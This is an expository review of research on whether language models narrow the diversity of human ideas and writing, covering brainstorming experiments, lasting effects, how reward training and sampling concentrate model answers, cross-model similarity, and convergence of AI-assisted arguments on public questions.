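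### When AI ideas make a group more varied

The clearest contrary result comes from Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They recruited 844 volunteers, many of them through a newsletter for creative professionals and internet forums. Each volunteer saw a set of example uses for an object such as a tyre or a shoe, ranked them by creativity and submitted one new use. In the control condition, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other conditions, the set also contained a few or many ideas from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with or without a label identifying them as AI-generated.

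Ashkinaze and colleagues collected 3,414 ideas in chains of 20, with seven chains for each object in each condition. Every submitted idea became an example for the people who came next in the chain, so an idea could spread as it might in a meeting.

The pools with many AI examples were more diverse than the control pools. Ignoring ties, a random diversity value from the AI condition exceeded one from the control condition about 65% of the time with labels and 63% without. These percentages correspond to a Cliff's delta of 0.31 and 0.26, where 0 means neither condition tends to have larger values and 1 means every value in one condition is larger than every value in the other. With few AI examples, diversity rose only when the ideas had no label, and only slightly (0.11). The originality of the ideas, as scored by a computer model that predicts human ratings, did not differ between the conditions.

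The changes along the chains help explain this. Without AI examples, the ideas became more alike. The distance between them (multiplied by 100) fell by 0.39 with each step, or about 7 points from the start of a chain to its end. With many AI examples, the slope was 0.53 to 0.57 higher, which made it roughly flat. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people in the control chains were converging on one another's ideas and that ChatGPT's ideas partly reset the process. ChatGPT generated its ideas without access to the chain, so it could not simply continue in the group's direction.

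Much of the disagreement with the earlier experiments thus comes from using different baselines. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who worked alone. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared people who saw AI ideas with people who saw only each other's. People can also fixate on human examples, which can narrow the range of ideas, and AI ideas may be more varied than human ones. Both situations occur in policy-making. Officials may draft proposals separately, like Doshi and Hauser's writers, or in a committee where they have already heard each other's ideas, as in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues.

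The participants saw ChatGPT's ideas mixed in with other people's and didn't ask it for anything themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure and warn that actively working with a model may have the opposite effect. Someone who has a finished answer on the screen can hand it in, whereas these participants had to rank several ideas and then write their own. If a committee pasted its notes into a chat and asked for more ideas, the model would also continue from what the group had already said, which it didn't do in the study.

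AI ideas could also widen the range within each group while narrowing it across groups, as in the invented example of the ten towns. The experiment is some evidence against this, because the diversity score covered all the ideas in a condition, not just those within one chain. That score was the median distance between pairs of ideas, which hardly changes when a few people submit nearly the same thing. But averages, which are more sensitive to such repeats, pointed in the same direction.

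These results don't show what would happen with questions harder than what to do with a tyre. People may rely more on AI when a task is difficult, since participants' ideas resembled labelled AI ideas more for the harder objects. But there were only five objects, so this pattern could easily be chance.

Holzner and colleagues included this study among their 28, but used it only to compare the creativity of people and AI. It isn't one of the four studies they used to estimate the effect on diversity, perhaps because its participants saw AI ideas without working with a model. Including it would have pulled that estimate towards zero.

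### Does the similarity last?

If people's ideas stay alike after they stop using AI, an organisation can't restore variety just by asking staff to brainstorm without it. Liu and colleagues tested for this lasting similarity over a month. On day 1, all 61 students worked without AI. For the next five days, 31 used ChatGPT with GPT-4 and the other 30 did not. Everyone again worked without AI on day 7, and on day 30 they listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average similarity of ideas within each group, with days 2 to 6 combined.

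| | Uses for objects, no AI | Uses for objects, ChatGPT group | Product features, no AI | Product features, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody uses AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Days 2–6 (one group uses ChatGPT) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Day 7 (nobody uses AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Day 30 (nobody uses AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |

The gain in creativity had largely disappeared by day 7. Some of the extra similarity remained, and the gap between the groups on day 30 was a little under half of what it was during use. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenisation persists, but the evidence is weak. The gap was twice as large on day 30 as on day 7, which is odd for an after-effect and may reflect the choice of a sponge as the object. Another measure of the spread of the listed uses showed no difference between the groups on day 7. The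 p-value for day 30 (0.001 or less) probably overstates the certainty of the result, because similarity scores compare pairs, and the 435 pairs that thirty people make are not independent observations.

Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, used a much larger sample of 1,100 people across two experiments, but tested them only minutes later. In one experiment, participants listed uses for three objects. Some had no help, some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and some saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as "combine" and "adapt". Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute before listing uses for a new object without help.

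Earlier AI help did not make people more original or more productive in this last round. In some cases their ideas were less original and more alike, and Kumar and colleagues attribute the lasting homogenisation to the strategies. People who have learned the same seven strategies can keep applying them to new objects, whereas an idea for using a tyre is of little help with a shoe. If the same holds for policy, an official who borrows a model's way of breaking down a problem could carry it into later decisions more easily than any particular proposal.

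Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that a short period of AI use did not broadly change people's creative thinking in a design task. De Rooij and Biskjaer did find a lasting effect when they pooled the few studies that gave people a new task after using AI, but they call this evidence preliminary. Some similarity can probably persist for a while after people stop using AI. It is unknown whether years of daily use would have a larger effect, and the longest follow-up in these experiments is a month.

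### Style and ideas outside the laboratory

The largest body of evidence from everyday writing concerns style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. Most were Reddit stories, articles from the local news site Patch and abstracts of computer-science papers, which they used to track how much the complexity of people's writing varied from month to month. This variation declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although the decline among the abstracts had begun earlier and then became steeper. Among the stories and abstracts, but not the news articles, the share of text that a detector attributed to AI also predicted later falls in variation. Changes in who was writing could explain some of this.

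Sourati and colleagues therefore also had three models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. This generally made the writing more uniform, reducing the variance of its complexity by 21–50%. Yet 87% of the polished versions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their originals.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release, summarises the result as more similar writing styles without a change in overall meaning. This does not show that AI leaves the range of ideas intact, because the meaning scores compare each text only with its own polished version, not one person's ideas with another's. The writers had also decided what to say before a model edited their text. The result suggests that a council which writes its own proposal and then asks a model to improve the wording will mostly keep its proposal, but it provides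 little evidence about what happens when a council asks a model what to propose.

Even polishing can remove information that matters when people disagree about values. Software that guesses an author's traits from a text was, on average, about six percentage points less accurate after polishing. It also labelled more Republican authors as Democrats and rated authors as having stronger moral concerns and less empathy. An official reading polished public comments might also find it harder to tell what kind of person wrote each one.

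In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, both within an essay and between applicants. This differs from Sourati and colleagues' result less than it seems to, because variety of words is not variation in complexity, and applicants can ask a model what to write about as well as how to phrase it.

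Comparing essays from different years can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from other changes in admissions, but in three controlled experiments, people who used AI also produced more varied wording and less varied ideas. Human and AI raters still judged the later essays more creative, even when they considered many essays together. Someone reading a stack of AI-assisted proposals might likewise be impressed by the varied wording and miss how much the proposals have in common.

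## Why do language models keep offering the same ideas?

Ten councils that ask one language model the same question about homelessness are likely to get similar answers, because a few answers take up most of the probability. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could instead spread its answers over everything those people have suggested. The councils would then get quite different lists, even though they were drawing on the same probability distribution. The usual explanations for the concentration are overlapping training data, post-training that rewards preferred answers, and sampling that favours likely text.

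### Overlapping training data

Many developers probably train their base models (models that have not yet had any post-training) on much the same text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on whether models' legal judgments match people's, points to Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, as a likely reason different companies' models answer alike. This is hard to confirm because companies rarely publish their training data.

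Shared data could explain why models agree with one another, but not why so much of the probability goes to one answer. Models also do not seem to be simply repeating whichever word is most common in their training text. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) sent 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. For only 14 of the 96 requests did the models' top answer have the highest word frequency of all the answers they gave. "Carrot" made up 92% of the vegetables named and "potato" less than 1%, although "potato" is the more common word. Choosing among the models' answers in proportion to word frequency would produce their top answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time.

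Word frequency is a crude test, since people write "potato" in recipes far more often than as an example of a vegetable. Still, the result shows that something other than word frequency must determine the models' most common answer.

### Rewarding preferred answers

In the usual form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with a higher predicted reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before this training, $\pi(y)$ its probability afterwards and $r(y)$ its reward. The aim is to find the $\pi$ that maximises

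$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; b\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and grows as $\pi$ moves away from $p$. The number $b$ sets how heavily this drift counts. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero, on the condition that the probabilities add up to one, makes $\ln(\pi(y)/p(y))$ equal to $r(y)/b$ plus a constant. The new probabilities are therefore proportional to the old ones times an exponential:

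$$\pi(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,e^{r(y')/b}}.$$

Suppose a model must name one way to reduce homelessness. It suggests a night shelter 50% of the time, a rent subsidy 30% and converting empty offices 20%. The rewards for these suggestions are 1, 0.5 and 0, and $b$ is 0.25.

| Invented example | Share before | Reward | $e^{r/b}$ | Share × $e^{r/b}$ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
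| Night shelter | 50% | 1 | 54.6 | 27.3 | 92% |
| Rent subsidy | 30% | 0.5 | 7.4 | 2.2 | 7% |
| Office conversion | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1% |

The effective number of options falls from 2.8 to 1.4. This can happen even if raters thought converting offices was only somewhat less good than a shelter. With a heavier penalty, $b = 1$, the shares would be 66%, 24% and 10%. If all three rewards were equal, the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. So reward training narrows the range of answers when the rewards favour answers that were already common, and the effect is stronger when the penalty for drift is light.

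In value-laden decisions, training can also exaggerate the majority's preference, because the reward model combines the preferences of people who disagree. Developers commonly fit the reward model so that the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60% of raters prefer a shelter to a flat, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $b = 0.25$, training multiplies the odds of suggesting a shelter by $1.5^4$, or about 5. A model that used to suggest each option half the time would then suggest the shelter 84% of the time, although only 60% of raters prefer it. A user who sees one answer would not see that the raters disagreed.

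*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) also found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less well for answers on which the raters' preferences diverged, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. The study used a large set of answers to open-ended questions, each judged by 25 people.

### Sampling that favours likely text

After training, the software that runs a model picks each token using the model's probabilities. A common method, top-p sampling with a setting of 0.9, keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough to reach a combined 90%, and discards the rest. Suppose each of the three homelessness options is a single token. Before reward training, the top two reach only 80%, so all three stay available. Afterwards, the shelter alone has 92%, so the other two can never appear.

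The obvious remedy is a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities before each pick, but this works on tokens rather than ideas. Deng and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not close the gap between GPT-4o and people. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model converse with one another at different temperatures. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, about 36-fold but did not widen its range of subjects. The distance in meaning between later and earlier parts of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

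Many users couldn't change the temperature anyway. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make answers nearly identical each time, 47 of the 105 models still gave answers as varied as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Step-by-step reasoning, another default setting, made answers more conventional in 22 of the 25 models that let users switch it off.

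### How much of the similarity comes from the base model?

If reward training were the main cause, models' answers should vary widely until that stage and much less after it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this on four openly published models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on example requests with good answers and involves no reward. After that stage, repeated answers to the same question already had an average similarity above 0.7 for most of the 100 open-ended questions, and the later stages raised it only slightly. Different ideas about the same question typically score about 0.7 too, so this result is stronger evidence of when the scores rose than that the ideas were the same.

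In other experiments, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about a thousand examples. Thirty of these showed the form of a metaphor without mentioning any of the five topics tested later. This training was enough to bring out a dominant comparison for four of the topics. The researchers then added one example for each topic. When the example used the comparison that was already most common, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When the example compared time to a sandwich, the model kept comparing time to a river until the example had been repeated five to seven times.

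Base models can keep producing the same ideas without any fine-tuning. When Fortier and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to complete a sentence about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Two other base models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, compared time to a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of answers.

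Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies similarity that is already present in the base model. This is plausible, but base models are less distinct from chatbots than they used to be. All three models came out in 2024 or 2025, so their training text probably included conversations with earlier chatbots, and a cheerful opening may simply cue them to imitate ChatGPT. Fortier and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others. They also studied only metaphors on five topics, in fairly small models.

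Parikh's census supports part of their conclusion with a different method. In one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, 23% of the base model's answers matched the most common answer across all 105 models. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training. Some of the first increase came from the model learning to give an answer at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities of about six common answers to each request. The base models tested already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of cases, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning didn't change how often that answer ranked first, but it raised the answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

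Post-training sometimes introduces a common answer that the base model rarely or never gave. When Parikh asked versions of one model from different stages of training to pick any word, the base version never gave "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%, and later stages reduced it to 2%. Post-training can also make models with the same base differ widely in how often they repeat an answer. Two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model share a base, but when each of 96 requests was made eight times, one version gave the same answer every time for 35 requests and the other for only 7.

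Base models thus seem to supply much of the ranking of answers, while post-training determines how strongly the top answer dominates. This fits the formula, which has $p(y)$ as a factor, but the reward stages did far less in these open models than in the worked example. Companies don't release the intermediate stages of their best models, so the balance could be different in those models.

### One store of knowledge instead of many

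Deng and colleagues attribute the similarity between sessions to a lack of what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person holds a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, while every session with a model starts from the same knowledge. In their experiment, ideas from 99 people covered 208 combinations of activity, need and product type, while ideas from 99 GPT-4o sessions covered 89.

The other part of their account is fixation, which limited people's lists and the model's about equally. Each new idea added only about a third of the new categories it could have.

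Pooling many people's knowledge does not by itself make a model's first ideas more alike. Suppose one person in a hundred would start with an app that follows bird migration. A model that had learned exactly how often people have each idea would start with that app in one session out of a hundred, and ten of its sessions would be as varied as ten people picked at random. For the sessions to be less varied, something must also shift probability towards the most common ideas, or the training text must contain a narrower range of ideas than people would think of. Deng and colleagues do include post-training in their account, and it probably explains much of the loss of variety.

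Partitioning matters more for what users can do about the repeated ideas. For example, a council knows that the school on its high street is empty, but a model has that information only if someone provides it. Persona prompting works similarly, by giving each session a different starting point.

### Do different companies' models agree?

A council that worries about getting the same ideas as its neighbour could try another company's model. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, examined how much that would help. They gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests: listing unusual uses for objects, writing a chain of associated words and naming ten unrelated words. Their main comparison uses only seven models, one per company, because including closely related models could inflate the similarity.

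Individually, the models scored about as well as people, but their answers were much more alike. For unusual uses, the average distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between two models' lists was 0.46, against 0.74 between two people's. The gap was smaller for the ten unrelated words, at 0.67 against 0.82. Some of the gap for unusual uses reflects phrasing. When Wenger and Kenett compared only single-word uses, the distances were 0.71 and 0.85, which halved the gap.

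They also compared five models from Meta's Llama series with one another. The average distance was 0.441, almost the same as the 0.445 between models from different companies. If that holds more widely, switching to another company's model adds hardly more variety than switching to another model in the same series.

Parikh's census compares one-word answers, which either match or don't, so it needs no embeddings. When asked for a tree, the models said "oak" 95% of the time, and in 28 of the 96 requests a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. When the models could choose any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with older surveys of American students. The top answer made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. In the 14 categories with complete data, with each model given one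 vote, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

Even the less common answers were similar. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91% of the time. When asked for an unusual fruit, 44 models gave durian 44% of the time.

The students were clearly more uniform than the models only when asked to name a country. Two-thirds of them named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers. Partitioned knowledge explains this result, since the students all lived in the same place. Students from ten countries would presumably have named about ten different ones.

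The census is good evidence that models concentrate on the same answers, but we can infer little from it about how many different housing policies they would suggest in a page of text. Naming a tree calls for little originality, and it does no harm if every model names an oak.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reanalysis

Jiang and colleagues tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models each answer 100 of them 50 times. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues call this pattern an "Artificial Hivemind". For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used several of the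 same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

The paper compares such scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated questions to show that they are high. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than answers to unrelated questions. In answers from 43 of the original models, between 20% and 32% of the pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same question scored above 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm had sorted the ideas.

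A real effect remains within single models, since in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of same-model pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The evidence that different models share ideas looks weaker. Their average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 start at about the level Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, so some pairs of models may share a topic and a style more than ideas. The census and the tests by Wenger and Kenett are better evidence on this point because they include people.

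The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the models' answers appeared to form two clusters, one around a river and one around a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues sorted those answers by content, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. Rivers were about as common in their own sample. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and without human answers we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

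They also tested five rewordings of the request, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five raised the diversity of the embeddings, which suggests that changes to training aren't the only way to help. It is less clear whether the rewordings produced more ideas. With the strongest ones, the share of sortable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

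### Are newer models more varied?

Wright and colleagues studied a different kind of variety, in the factual claims that models make. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, and collected about 70 million claims, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). They found that the range of claims has generally widened over time. But even GPT-5, the model with the most varied claims, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search.

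Search's advantage is not surprising, because it returns pages by many different writers, though someone who reads only the first result won't benefit. Letting a model retrieve documents before it answers also widened the range of claims. For topics tied to one country, the models' knowledge from training reflected English-language sources more than local-language ones. A council outside the English-speaking world might therefore get ideas that suit another country's housing law.

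Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, which compared answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between lists of unusual uses from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. For the questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, the average distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

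Both trends can be real, because Patel and colleagues measured how much models differ from each other, while Wright and colleagues measured how much each model's own answers vary. For example, one model might suggest options A to C and another D to F, and a year later both might suggest A to E. Each model would then offer more options than before, but both would offer the same ones, and the total would have fallen from six to five. Some of the convergence could also be in style, since Patel and colleagues used embeddings and did not control for answer length. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones. Several companies' models became more conventional from one release to the next, but some of the newer Claude models became less so.

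### Model text as training data

Some researchers fear that the narrowing will reinforce itself. People publish text written with AI help, and developers train the next models on that text, in which rare ideas have become rarer. The feared result, called knowledge collapse, is that people reach human knowledge only through an ever narrower selection of views.

Chance alone can remove a rare idea. An option that makes up 1% of a model's answers has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being missing from a random sample of 100 answers. A new model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Reward training speeds up this loss. In the invented example, if the next model started from the shares of 92%, 7% and 1%, with the same rewards and penalty, the night shelter would rise to 98.9% and the office conversion would fall to about 0.01%.

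The result depends heavily on how much human text remains. If half of each new model's starting shares came from the original human text, the narrowing would stop after a few rounds, with the three options at about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. The office conversion would be very rare but would not vanish.

Fortier and colleagues and Parikh both cite experiments in which models that learn repeatedly from model-written text lose their rarest outputs. There is much less evidence from models in actual use. Parikh points to the more repetitive of the two DeepSeek versions, which was trained partly on another model's output. But the more varied version also has model-written text in its training history, so such text does not always have this effect. Parikh also searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. In one part of the data, an artificial random-word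 tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. One model's habits could pass to another through such data, but this evidence is only a correlation.

Models can also narrow their range without retraining, by continuing from their own text. Kong and colleagues let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds without a set topic, and repeated this with five different models. The vocabulary kept growing, but the last 500 rounds stayed close in meaning to the first ten. In a separate comparison matched by topic and length, people's discussions on Reddit ranged more widely. None of 13 remedies, including mixing models from different companies, reliably prevented this narrowing. A single model continuing from its own text showed a similar pattern, so the cause is probably closer to fixation than to agreement among models. The conversations had no task and, in the basic version,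 no new outside information, but a council using AI would normally supply both.

Experiments have produced the loop through training data under controlled conditions, but nobody has shown that it explains why today's models are alike. Wright and colleagues found a widening range of claims, which is some evidence that the loop has not yet outweighed other changes in how developers build models.

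## Do AI-assisted arguments on public questions converge?

Most of the evidence so far comes from stories, products and one-word answers, none of which require taking a side. Kim and colleagues tested whether models also agree on contested public questions. They used 1,039 short human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which several invited writers answered the same question. They also used 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the magazine Boston Review, in which commissioned writers reply to a lead essay. The subjects ranged from drug enforcement to salt shakers in restaurants. Models from five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax) then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

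### What models write when they see only the question

In the simplest condition, each model received only the question and wrote several separate essays. Another language model then summarized the main argument of every human and AI essay in one sentence, and judged how much each pair of arguments in a debate overlapped. The unique rate is the expected share of arguments in a random sample that don't substantially overlap with any other argument in the sample. Samples are of equal size, here at most five arguments. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, two of the nine writers made overlapping arguments. If a random sample of five includes one of these arguments, it has a 50% chance of leaving out the other, so each counts as half unique.

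In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In the Boston Review forums the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums. The table gives some of the arguments in the cleanliness debate. The last column is for models asked to write a diverse set of essays.

| Main argument | Human writers (of 9) | Models, question only (of 5) | Models, diverse set (of 5) |
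|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but stop chasing total sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Teach and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Social change in the 19th century started the obsession and advertisers keep it going | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Ideas of cleanliness vary between cultures, which causes misunderstandings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is mainly a search for the sacred | 1 | 0 | 1 |
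| Americans are inconsistent, with different habits in private and in public | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The answer that all five models gave is sensible, and two people gave it too. Such overlap is typical. In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' arguments overlapped with at least one human argument, but the models kept producing the same arguments.

The 3.4% figure is based on one representative argument that Kim and colleagues picked from each model's essays, so it leaves out any variety in those essays. It shows that the models' typical arguments coincide, but five people who each asked a different model once would probably see somewhat more variety than the figure suggests.

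The models' essays also expressed weaker positions. In the 97 debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of human essays were strongly for or against, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. Few essays in either group were neutral (7.2% and 9.4%), so the difference is mostly that more of the models' essays were mildly for or against. These labels, which a model assigned on a five-point scale, are fairly rough. They matched one researcher's hand labels for 70% of a sample of 20 essays.

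### Asking for diverse answers

People brainstorming would ask for several different answers, so Kim and colleagues also told each model to write a very diverse set of essays in a single reply, one for each human writer in the debate. Within these sets, the share of unique arguments was 45% for GPT, 58% for Claude and 82% for Gemini. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3.4%, which compares arguments across five models rather than within one model's set. The prompt increased the number of different arguments each model gave, but it's less clear how much it widened the range across all the models.

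A single model's diverse set covered between 50% and 55% of the distinct human arguments, and all five sets together covered 73.9%. On average, 2.45 of the five models found a given human argument. If the models had missed arguments independently, the five together would have covered about 97% ($1 - 0.51^5$). The models evidently tend to miss the same arguments, so consulting more of them helps less than one might hope.

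The missing arguments were mostly rare ones. The five sets covered 98.1% of the arguments made by several human writers, but 67.8% of those made by only one. Together with the overall coverage of 73.9%, this implies that about four-fifths of the distinct human arguments were each made by only one writer. Broad, direct answers to the question were easier to recover than narrow proposals and arguments tied to a particular example.

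In the newspaper debates, between 40% and 52% of the added arguments, depending on the model, matched nothing that a human had written. One debate asked whether overcrowded national parks should restrict access. All five models argued for restrictions and reservation systems, which none of the four human writers had done, while one writer argued for higher entrance fees, which no model did. The counts cover only main arguments, though, so a model may well have mentioned fees in passing.

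Different models made some of the same additions. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, every model's diverse set included the argument that technology workers are needed in government to fix poor public services. None of the human writers had argued this. An addition like this gives every user the same extra option.

Having a model choose from the longer list could undo part of the gain. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators, including reward models of the kind used in post-training, on debates that had both shared and unique arguments. Among human essays, the evaluators favoured the shared arguments in 59% to 75% of debates. Part of this preference may reflect quality, since some arguments are common because they are good.

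### Are invited writers a fair comparison?

An editor who commissions five essays on one question wants a range of views, so the contributors to these debates were probably more varied than five people picked at random, or five council officers. Some of the gap between 65.3% and 3.4% must come from how the editors chose contributors.

Comparing supporting reasons among essays that share a main argument reduces this problem, because editors presumably had less influence there. In 16 newspaper debates, at least three human writers and all five models made the same main argument. In these debates, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting reasons were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. On a stricter test, which counts only equivalent reasons as matches, the figures were 94.9% and 60.6%. The gap in percentage points is similar on both tests, but the human share of unique reasons is about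 four and a half times the models' on the first test and about one and a half times on the stricter one.

Humans and models also gave different kinds of supporting reasons. A human writer on cycling safety wanted bicycle lanes physically separated from cars, and one on cybersecurity wanted companies to use complex passwords and patch their software often. A model writing about cybersecurity explained that breaches create externalities, meaning costs that fall on people outside the company. That explanation is less useful than the password advice to someone collecting options.

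Kim and colleagues also gave the models each human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised background, and asked for an essay from that person's point of view. When one model wrote as several people who shared a main argument, only 18.4% of its supporting reasons were unique. So the models' lack of an assigned identity doesn't explain much of the gap.

The choice of contributors has the opposite effect on coverage. When all the writers in each debate are counted, 61.9% of human arguments are unique, so the other contributors, a little over four on average, matched only 38% of what a given writer argued. One model's diverse set of about five essays covered 50–55% of the distinct human arguments. These figures are not strictly comparable, and editors lower the 38% when they choose contributors who won't repeat each other. Still, a second panel of human writers might not have covered more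 than the model did.

Reliance on a model as judge is probably a smaller problem. Two researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments, and each agreed with the judge 93% of the time on whether a pair substantially overlapped, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. Because the same model wrote all the one-sentence summaries, differences in phrasing should also matter less than they do with embeddings. The judge could still miss more overlap between human essays than between model essays, but it would have to miss far more to produce a gap of 60 points. Memorised debates are not the main cause of the gap either. In six recent forums, most of them too new for at least some of the models to have trained on, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

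The biggest limitation is that no person helped write the model essays. They show what a user gets by pasting in a question and accepting the answer. Most users have opinions of their own, and some will put them into the prompt or the final text.

### People who write with a model's suggestions

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the earliest well-known experiment on this question. The researchers hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. When using a model, writers had to request suggestions at least five times per essay. Each request brought up five possible continuations, and writers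 could reject them all.

Writers accepted about 70% of the models' suggestions, and the models wrote roughly a third of each essay. Padmakumar and He summarised the essays into key points and measured the overlap in wording between essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant, which fits the idea that training on human preferences concentrates a model's answers. That increase was small, about 8%, and much smaller than the difference between people and models in the newspaper debates, as one would expect when people write two-thirds of the text themselves.

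Padmakumar and He traced the loss of variety to the text that InstructGPT contributed. The key points that writers typed themselves were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. If this holds generally, it is reassuring, because the model would add less varied text without changing people's own ideas. But the program attributed each point to whoever typed most of the matching sentence, so an idea that a writer took from a suggestion and typed out could count as the writer's own.

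Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that AI-assisted arguments on public questions do converge. They analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text at the cursor. Topics raised in a suggestion were much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after allowing for text that the writer had accepted directly. In interviews, 19 other participants watched replays of their own sessions, and they often described judging a suggestion before they had worked out what they wanted to argue. They still felt fully in control. The assistant was based on GPT-3 and was designed to argue for one side, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary assistants, but their suggestions probably also arrive before the writer's own ideas.

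The timing of access to a chatbot also seems to matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who had a model from the start of an essay task had more arguments in common with it than people who got access late. Those who had it early and then lost it gained little from working alone afterwards.

The effect persists with newer models. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people wrote argumentative and creative essays, some of them with a recent model such as Claude Opus 4.6. Essays written with a single general assistant were better than those written without AI, but their ideas were more alike. People who used two assistants in different roles produced more varied ideas than those who used the single assistant.

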